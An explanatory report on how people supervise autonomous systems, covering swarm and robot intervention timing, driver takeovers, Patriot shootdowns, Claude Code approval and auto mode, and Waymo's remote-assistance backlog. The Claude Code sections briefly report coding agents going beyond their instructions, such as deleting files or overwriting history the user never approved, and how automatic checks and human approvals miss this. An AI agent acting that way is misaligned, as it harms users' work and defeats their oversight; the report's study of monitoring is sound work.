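Straight-line prediction works less well for a system that slows down as it approaches its goal. In the constructed example, the slow coordinate starts at 10 and initially moves at 1 unit a second. A straight-line display would put it at about −6 after 16 seconds, when it will be at 2. An operator who trusted that display would switch after eight seconds and save very little time. The display would have to base its predictions on the rule the swarm follows.

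Delay also makes it much harder to intervene at the best moment. The operator would have to send the command over Walker's link at 6.1 seconds for it to take effect at 16.1 seconds. At 6.1 seconds, the screen would still show the swarm as it was about four seconds before the goal changed.

### Can people learn the best moment?

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested how well people time their interventions. Participants had to choose when to redirect a swarm that was settling into one formation towards another. The researchers compared their timing with the calculated optimum and concluded that people can learn to come close to it.

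Li, Nam and colleagues note in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that participants in the 2015 experiment still almost always gave their inputs before the optimal time. This may have been partly sensible if they were unsure of the best time. In the constructed example, an operator who switches too early never takes longer than the 44 seconds of an immediate switch, but one who switches too late can lose any amount of time.

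The display also mattered in the 2015 experiment, where participants could do better when they could see the *consensus variables*, the quantities on which the robots gradually agree. Sycara explains that people usually recognize a group's movement because its members share a direction or speed, and that robots changing formation offer few such cues. In the constructed example, someone watching the robots on a map might not know that one coordinate is slow. A simple bar showing this coordinate falling towards a mark at 2 would make the right moment to intervene easy to see.

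Training might also help. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who had early guidance on how to use an AI partner's help in a logistics task formed more robust teams than people who learned at their own pace. The task did not involve steering a swarm, so the study only indirectly supports teaching operators when to act.

Software could instead calculate when the operator should intervene. Nagavalli and colleagues provided an algorithm for this in 2014, but it has to compute how long the swarm would take to settle after inputs at many different times. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests an estimate that needs less computation, based on the time since the last intervention, how accurately the swarm holds its direction and how closely it stays together.

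People may not use such help when they have it. Li and colleagues gave 11 participants software that could plan a sequence of swarm behaviours, and compared them with 10 who had to plan by hand. The first group used the software for only about a quarter of their sequences, and their routes were not significantly shorter. This was partly because the software could take eight seconds to produce a plan and sometimes seemed not to account for obvious obstacles. It also left the hardest part to the participants, who had to decide how long each behaviour should last before the software chose the behaviours. An aid that chooses the timing might be more useful, but this experiment didn't test one.

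### How long to leave a stuck robot

With a single robot, the operator usually waits for a different reason, which is that the robot may solve the problem without help. Suppose that half of all stops are temporary and end after 20 seconds on average, at a constant chance per second, while the other half last until someone intervenes. The longer a robot has been standing still, the less likely it is that the stop is temporary:

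| Time stuck | Chance that the stop is temporary |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 40 | 12% |

Now suppose that an intervention costs as much as 60 seconds of the robot's time, mainly because it takes the operator away from other work. Waiting one more second costs one second. The chance that the robot frees itself in that second is the chance that the stop is temporary, divided by 20. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

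(chance that the stop is temporary ÷ 20) × 60 > 1

which means as long as the chance is above one third. It falls below that after about 14 seconds, so the operator should wait that long and then step in.

Some people seem to follow a rule like this. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. One participant with intermediate experience reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

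The researchers used the simulator, control interface and maps from the CSIRO team's field robots. They divided the participants into 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators. Everyone watched the same recordings of four tunnel scenarios, each with a built-in failure such as a narrow passage or a steep slope. Participants could intervene once in each scenario, by placing a waypoint. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later ran the simulation from that point to see how much the robot explored.

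Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups, often before the robot had reached the built-in failure. They tended to react to obvious signs such as a halt or a nearby wall. More experienced people gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Even so, one experienced operator thought afterwards that the robot would have corrected itself if they had waited a little longer.

The robot showed no statistically significant increase in exploration after a novice intervened, compared with no help. It explored more after help from the intermediate and experienced groups. Novices also placed worse waypoints. In one scenario, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow tunnel that it couldn't handle, while experienced operators more often directed it away from the trouble. The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of giving a better command,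 so it doesn't show that the novices should have waited.

The limit of one intervention also penalized acting early. A novice who helped too soon could not help again when the robot reached the real obstacle, whereas an operator at work could. The experienced group also had only five members, and the analysis seems to treat each person's four attempts as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

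The third scenario shows how hard it is to tell when to intervene by watching the robot. The robot ran well for most of the mission, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. On average, the robot explored more alone than with human help, because people had mostly used their only intervention before the mistake, when nothing was seriously wrong.

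Confidence was a poor guide to who should intervene. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2, though eight participants' ratings were missing. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help, but in the third scenario it was moving normally, so nothing would have prompted it to ask.

### When the operator can't afford to wait

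The 14-second rule applies when each second of standing still loses one second of the robot's time. If each second of waiting loses more than 1.5 seconds, the operator should step in at once by the same calculation. Even a small danger can raise the loss above that threshold. Suppose a robot with an hour of work left is on a slippery slope, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each second of falling and breaking. The risk alone loses an average of 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 3.6 seconds of work for every second of waiting.

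Neglect benevolence has a similar problem, because arrival time doesn't measure what happens on the way. In the swarm example, an immediate switch takes the swarm up to a height of 5 within a few seconds and then across, while a delayed switch takes it along the bottom first. If there were a fire at (4, 0), the swarm that waited for the best moment to switch would reach it after about nine seconds. The delayed route is quicker overall, but it is better only if the operator knows it is safe.

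Operators who wait to learn more about a fault can also lose the chance to correct it. For example, a 737 MAX crew that waited to see whether MCAS would stop by itself might have had little control left by the time they acted.

However, acting quickly is safer only if the action reduces the danger. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) simulates a swarm that searches for the best of several sites, like honeybees looking for a nest. An operator can place beacons to attract the robots. In one test, traps that destroy robots surrounded the best site, and the simulated operator knew about the site but not the traps. With a weak beacon, which attracted only robots that came near it, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots. With a stronger one, which also drew robots out of their base, it lost at least 80%. Here, the intervention caused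 the irreversible harm, and the operator would have done better to wait for some of the first robots to return.

Ashcraft and colleagues tried to build that kind of caution into the software. It let only one to five robots leave toward a beacon until robots came back from there. The restriction worked well with simulated operators, but a test with 36 people was disappointing. The swarm chose the best site in 50% of runs with the restriction, compared with 61% when people could place one beacon at a time without it and 69% when they could place eight, though these overall differences were not statistically significant.

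The best amount of influence depended on how accurate people's information was. When the screen showed every site correctly, people with one unrestricted beacon did best, succeeding in 11 of 12 runs. Those with eight beacons succeeded in only 6 of 12, and in 4 runs the swarm never settled on a site. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators can prevent agreement by placing beacons repeatedly. But when the screen left out sites or rated them wrongly, people with eight beacons succeeded in 19 of 24 runs, and those with the restricted beacon in 9. The people with eight used the extra beacons to send robots out to check the map, so they found its errors by intervening often.

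## Whether the operator notices and is ready to act

Most operators intervene far less often than the people with eight beacons did. The better an autonomous system works, the more its operator's job is to watch, and people who mainly watch are slower to notice a failure and worse at dealing with it. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

### What watching does to people

Operators become less vigilant when nothing happens. An operator who has checked a robot's camera fifty times and found nothing wrong will probably look less carefully the next time. Even operators who keep looking can lose situation awareness, because people take in less information when they don't have to make decisions with it. Automation can also remove useful cues. For example, a driver who lets the car steer misses the slip on ice that they might have felt through the steering wheel.

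In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. The correlations below are on a scale from −1 to +1, and a positive number means the measure tended to rise with more automation.

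| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 (not quite significant) |

More automation improved performance while it worked and worsened performance when it failed. Both effects were larger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, although only two of the six measured performance after a failure. This is probably because a person who still chooses the action has to understand the situation.

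Jamieson and Skraaning found the opposite effect on awareness in nuclear plant operators. They doubt that laboratory results can be used to predict performance in a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The laboratory results are probably better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is in any particular control room.

People may also rely too much on a system they could have checked. Kahn and colleagues call this *automation bias* and describe two forms. In an error of omission, the person does nothing because the automation gave no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows the automation when it is wrong. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes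 in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts and other checks. Four months later, the regulators began investigating whether this remedy was adequate.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe mixed findings on partly automated cars, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road. Relying on automation is also reasonable up to a point. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, someone who checks it thoroughly will nearly always find nothing wrong, and each check takes effort.

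### How long drivers take to take over

The largest body of data on how quickly people can retake control comes from driving. In a car at level 3 of SAE's scale, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a *takeover request*. The *time budget* is the time between that request and the point where the car can no longer drive itself. *Takeover time* is how long the driver takes to intervene, usually by steering or braking.

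*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all done in simulators. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 75 metres in that time.

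Much of this range depends on how quickly people think they have to act. Participants who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, while those who got a 60-second countdown from the car took 19.8 seconds in another. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with a time budget of 3 seconds took 1.1 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.0. Takeover time therefore reflects motivation as well as ability, so the 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit.

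A fast takeover can still be a poor one. Drivers with very little time respond sooner, but Liang and colleagues report that they tend to overreact and control the car less well.

In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers took over more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, or if the request came as a sound or vibration and not just on a screen. Age had no consistent effect. The benefit of experience poses a problem for car makers, because drivers who rarely get takeover requests may have had no recent practice when the first real one comes.

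Average takeover times hide the slow drivers, a limitation that Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out in their own meta-analysis. If nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds. A time budget of 7 seconds is well above that average, yet one driver in ten misses it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread between drivers grew with the average, so a distraction that slows the typical driver slightly may slow the slowest drivers much more.

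Takeovers in real cars look faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure may be a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over. Simulators have a different weakness, which is that nobody can get hurt. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) note in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that researchers use them because they can't safely stage such risky situations on a real road.

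### Hands on the wheel and a clear picture of the road

A driver's hands can be back on the wheel before the driver understands what is happening. Liang and colleagues cite research in which the time people needed to get physically ready varied little across situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore count a takeover from the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. This is an imperfect sign of understanding, since a startled driver can easily jerk the wheel more than 2 degrees.

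In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. Their hands had to move the same distance in both cases, so they presumably spent most of the extra time working out where the other cars were. A phone conversation added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

Drivers also make their first input well before they are driving steadily. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) used data from two simulator experiments to measure how long drivers took to stabilise after a takeover. Their speed and steering became stable after eight to ten seconds, and their heart rate and skin conductance took longer. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels up to 280 metres before its speed and steering are stable.

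Many experiments give distracted drivers a time budget of 7 seconds, which leaves about four seconds after an average takeover. Liang and colleagues cite findings that drivers still have low situation awareness at that point and that many would need longer in real traffic. Researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these allow 2.65 seconds for the takeover, up to the first touch of the controls, and another 6.00 seconds as a buffer afterward.

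A longer time budget isn't always better, because drivers may take a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need, from signs such as where they are looking and what they are holding, and add a buffer. The car has to make that prediction before it issues the request, and researchers have yet to establish how large the buffer should be for different drivers and situations.

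There is no agreed measure of a good takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 in use, and some of them conflict. For example, abrupt braking keeps the driver further from a collision with the car in front, which is a success on one measure, but it is uncomfortable and may make the driver trust the system less.

Some evidence on who handles takeovers best also suggests that the hard part is mental. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), the best predictor of whether people avoided a collision during a takeover was working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, followed by hand-eye coordination and then driving experience. People who were better at holding back impulses had more collisions, perhaps because caution can delay a response.

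Pilots can have the same trouble. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew had control at once, but their inputs stalled the aircraft, and they did not recognize the stall despite the stall warning. Kahn and colleagues describe a flurry of other alerts that made it very hard to tell what was happening. An operator who misunderstands the situation when taking over may do more harm than one who takes over late.

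Regular requests for a decision might keep an operator more involved. In their master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people simulated videos of a ground robot with a drone scouting ahead. One version of the robot asked participants whether they wanted to take over, and another made all the decisions itself. People felt more responsible when the robot asked, and did not report a higher workload. When the drone's information contradicted the robot's sensors, they took over more often but were not significantly slower to decide. The scene may change before the robot reaches it, so Andersson and Othman suggest displaying how old the drone's view is. Their participants had nothing at stake, however, and feeling responsible doesn't guarantee a better decision.

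### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to intercept them. In its automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. In its semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but a person has to order the launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft that they had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people.

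The Army's guidance made automatic mode the default because operators have only moments to decide how to respond to a ballistic missile. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the launch, and that person approved firing at a wrongly identified target.

Kahn and colleagues trace this to how the Army had prepared its crews. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgement. Patriot had also been regarded as a success in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had learned the habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with the displays, the software and the operating rules, so the crews' habits were only part of the cause.

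Such a habit is dangerous even when the software is accurate. Suppose 5,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles pass a battery during a campaign. The software recognizes every missile but also mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, so 5 of its 15 alarms are false. A crew whose drills contained only real missiles would expect all 15 to be genuine. To object to a false alarm, the crew needs a reason to doubt the software, evidence independent of its classification, and time to compare the two.

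The US Navy took a different approach with AEGIS, a similar system for ships. Several sailors take part in identifying a target, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft could malfunction. But more human involvement does not prevent every mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Unlike the Patriot crews, who needed to doubt their system, the Vincennes crew needed to trust theirs, and both had little time to decide.

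### Approving every action

Supervisors of software agents usually have more time, but they may have to make far more decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command and file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

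In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how much this kind of approval protects people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check that uses an AI model to block risky actions. The published totals give the following breakdown:

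| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the tester could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone, as the table shows. Testers added little as a backup because they caught only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

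Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. The automatic check did equally well throughout. This is consistent with falling vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

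There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were working in a test environment and had no stake in the code, so a bad command would not have harmed them. Someone who might lose a week's work would probably read more carefully, and might also recognize that a harmless-looking command would delete the wrong files.

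Data from real users suggest that the problem extends beyond paid testers. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions, though this doesn't prove carelessness, because most actions are safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, so frequent requests may lead people to turn off the safeguard as well as neglect it.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

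Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

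### Watching and interrupting

A user can instead let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows that people move towards this as they gain experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

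A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work.

That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions may have a simpler cause. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while one who approves everything automatically can object only by interrupting, so the same number of objections would produce more interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Its data come from one company's product, and Claude classified much of what happened.

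Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 9% is therefore weak evidence about safety and can't be compared with the 13.6% from the approval experiment. Anthropic has not published how many dangerous commands people catch by watching.

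The number may be low. An agent can delete a folder in less time than it takes to read the command. By January 2026 the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and a person who watches one from start to finish faces the same decline in vigilance as someone watching a robot. Interrupting works best when mistakes build up slowly and can be reversed, as when an agent starts to rewrite the wrong part of a program. Software is unusually well suited to interruption because people can test the result before they use it.

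The agent can also stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it asked the user to choose between approaches. But like the driverless cars that ask for remote assistance, it asks only when it detects some uncertainty, and Anthropic notes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

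Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit commercially if regulators agreed. Its experiment does support the narrower point that a person's approval doesn't necessarily mean they have checked.

### Where to put the human decision

People seem to engage much more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they still have time to think, and it deals with what they want to achieve. A request to run one command comes in the middle of something else and is often hard to decipher. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they spot dangerous ones, since they may reject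 a plan because they prefer another approach.

People already make most of the decisions at the planning stage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or above. A person who can't judge a plan is unlikely to be much of a safeguard at the planning stage.

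Approving a plan can't settle everything in advance, because the agent may find halfway through that the quickest route involves deleting something the plan never mentioned. A sensible arrangement would let an automatic check handle routine actions and pass doubtful ones to the user. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 2 are dangerous. If the check catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of safe ones (the false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for the earlier version), it flags about six actions, roughly two of them dangerous. A user has much more reason to read six such requests than 1,000. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether people would catch more dangerous actions this way, and users would never see the ones the check missed.

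Cars and missile batteries leave less room for this, because a doubtful case may need a decision within seconds. If a driver needs about ten seconds to settle and the hazard is five seconds away, the car has to slow down or stop safely by itself. The driver can decide to take over earlier, for example a kilometre before roadworks. For a Patriot crew, many of the decisions that people had time to consider came before any target appeared, when the Army chose the default mode and the rules for identifying a threat.

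Claude Code also has a form of takeover request. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour. The request is likely to be far more useful if it explains what the agent was trying to do, what it has already changed and why auto mode blocked it, so that the user doesn't have to judge the next command without context.

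## One operator and many machines

An operator has a harder time answering a request for help when several machines can send one at the same time. The number of machines one person can serve depends on how long each runs without attention and how long it takes to help one. But when many machines have the same problem at once, even a large staff can fall behind within minutes.

### Fan-out

Suppose a robot works for 60 seconds and then needs the operator for 15. While it works, the operator can help four other robots for 15 seconds each, and by then the first needs help again. One person can therefore keep five robots going. In general,

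fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is the robot's neglect tolerance, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on the robot each time. The extra 1 is the robot the operator is helping at that moment.

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle at once, can be very low for difficult tasks. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reported a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could make their own plans and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. One person could therefore handle two of the planning robots but only one of the others.

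The formula leaves out switching time. An operator who turns to another robot first has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If that takes five seconds, each interaction lasts 20 seconds and fan-out drops from five to four. *FleetScape* (2026), which tested a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, added five seconds of switching time to the 33 seconds that pilots needed to steer a drone by hand. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, so one pilot could serve about seven drones if every interaction took 38 seconds. The study used this kind of estimate to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

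### When requests arrive together

The formula also assumes that robots take turns needing help. In practice, they may all run without trouble for three minutes and then get stuck at once. The table below shows the effect in a standard queueing model, where the averages are still 60 and 15 seconds, but both times vary at random and the operator helps one robot at a time.

| Robots | Working, on average | Waiting for the operator, on average | Average wait before help starts |
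|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 7 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 49 seconds |

If five robots took perfect turns needing help, four would always be working. When their requests come at random, only 3.2 are working on average, although the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Adding robots can't raise the average above four, because the operator can help at most four a minute and each then works for a minute. Together, the three robots added between the second and third rows contribute less than one robot's work.

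People seem to reach a similar limit in practice. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

Sharing one operator among several robots can still be worthwhile. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots that had to push objects out of the way. Handling 20 scenes one at a time could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time, compared with 25 minutes for four robots at once. The robots succeeded slightly less often when they shared an operator, which may be acceptable in a warehouse, where a failed attempt does little harm.

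An operator's average workload is a poor guide to how long machines wait for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot needed a person while it learned tasks such as handling a test tube, and estimated that ten such robots would occupy one operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. It warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

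Waymo's remote-assistance staff face the same problem on a larger scale. On 17 February 2026 Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents, including its emergency team, were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave the same figures on 31 March. By August the company was expanding to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the ratio may have changed since.

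Suppose a request takes an agent 30 seconds. By the fan-out formula, one agent can handle 43 cars only if each car runs for at least 21 minutes between requests. Outsiders can't check whether Waymo's cars run that long, because Waymo was one of the seven companies that refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help.

At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute, which is easily enough for a fleet that makes 60. A shared pool of agents also works better than assigning each agent 43 particular cars, because when some cars need more help, others usually need less.

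This advantage disappears when the same event affects many cars. If requests rise to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes there are 600 unanswered requests, and the next car waits more than four minutes. If demand then falls back to 60 requests a minute, the backlog shrinks by 80 a minute and takes another seven and a half minutes to clear.

Recovery takes longer if waiting cars create more work. Suppose 100 cars a minute need help for reasons of their own, which the agents can handle. A short burst then leaves a backlog, and each waiting car blocks others, which causes 0.3 further requests on average. Those cars block others in turn, so total demand is

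100 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 143 requests a minute

This is just over the agents' capacity, so the backlog keeps growing after the burst ends. It eventually stops growing, because a stopped car needs only one answer at a time, but by then a large part of the local fleet may be standing still.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator an account of the day, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added the city's records:

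| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
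| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for help created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, which kept them from adding to the traffic all at once and probably also spread out their requests.

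Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but some later accounts counted each stop as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that emergency workers moved, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

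Waymo fairly points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but the stops clearly did some harm. SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The city's staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number is probably higher.

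Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's slow responses to its cars therefore created extra work for the people trying to get the cars moved.

### Was it a shortage of agents?

The number of dark signals doesn't seem to explain the backlog by itself. Even if the cars had made all 7,000 crossings within one hour and asked for help at every one, they would have sent about 117 requests a minute. Seventy agents could clear that many at 30 seconds each if they had nothing else to do. Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty that evening or how long they took. Cars caught in gridlock may have needed much more than a quick confirmation. If each request takes five minutes, 70 agents can clear only 14 a minute.

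How Waymo handled the queue may also have mattered. Smith, the legal scholar who wants stricter rules for where a car may stop, suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He thinks this can cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the software treats each car independently. Smith was speculating from outside the company, but the arithmetic above is consistent with his suspicion.

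Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and argued that it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo's account partly supports him, since about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. In the constructed example, agents who face 200 requests a minute fall behind by 600 requests in the first ten minutes.

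But an earlier suspension would not have cleared the streets immediately. Reports to the city peaked in the two hours after Waymo stopped taking passengers, when its cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back past traffic lights that were out. A company that wants to withdraw a fleet in time has to start before its agents are overloaded, because the cars may need their help to get off the road.

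### One commander and a hundred robots

The US military has the opposite problem of too many operators for each uncrewed aircraft. *GURU* (2026) describes a baseline of at least one operator per aircraft. It also describes CODE, a DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

DARPA's OFFSET programme used much larger swarms, of up to 250 air and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied two commanders during the programme's final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available, plus at least 30 simulated ones. A commander in a virtual-reality headset sent the vehicles to search buildings and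 deal with mock enemies and bombs.

One person could do this because most commands went to groups. The commander would order a search of a building, and the software would choose suitable nearby vehicles. Drones with low batteries could automatically swap places with charged ones. If each command goes to ten robots, a fan-out of five means five groups, or fifty robots. This works only if the robots in a group don't need separate help.

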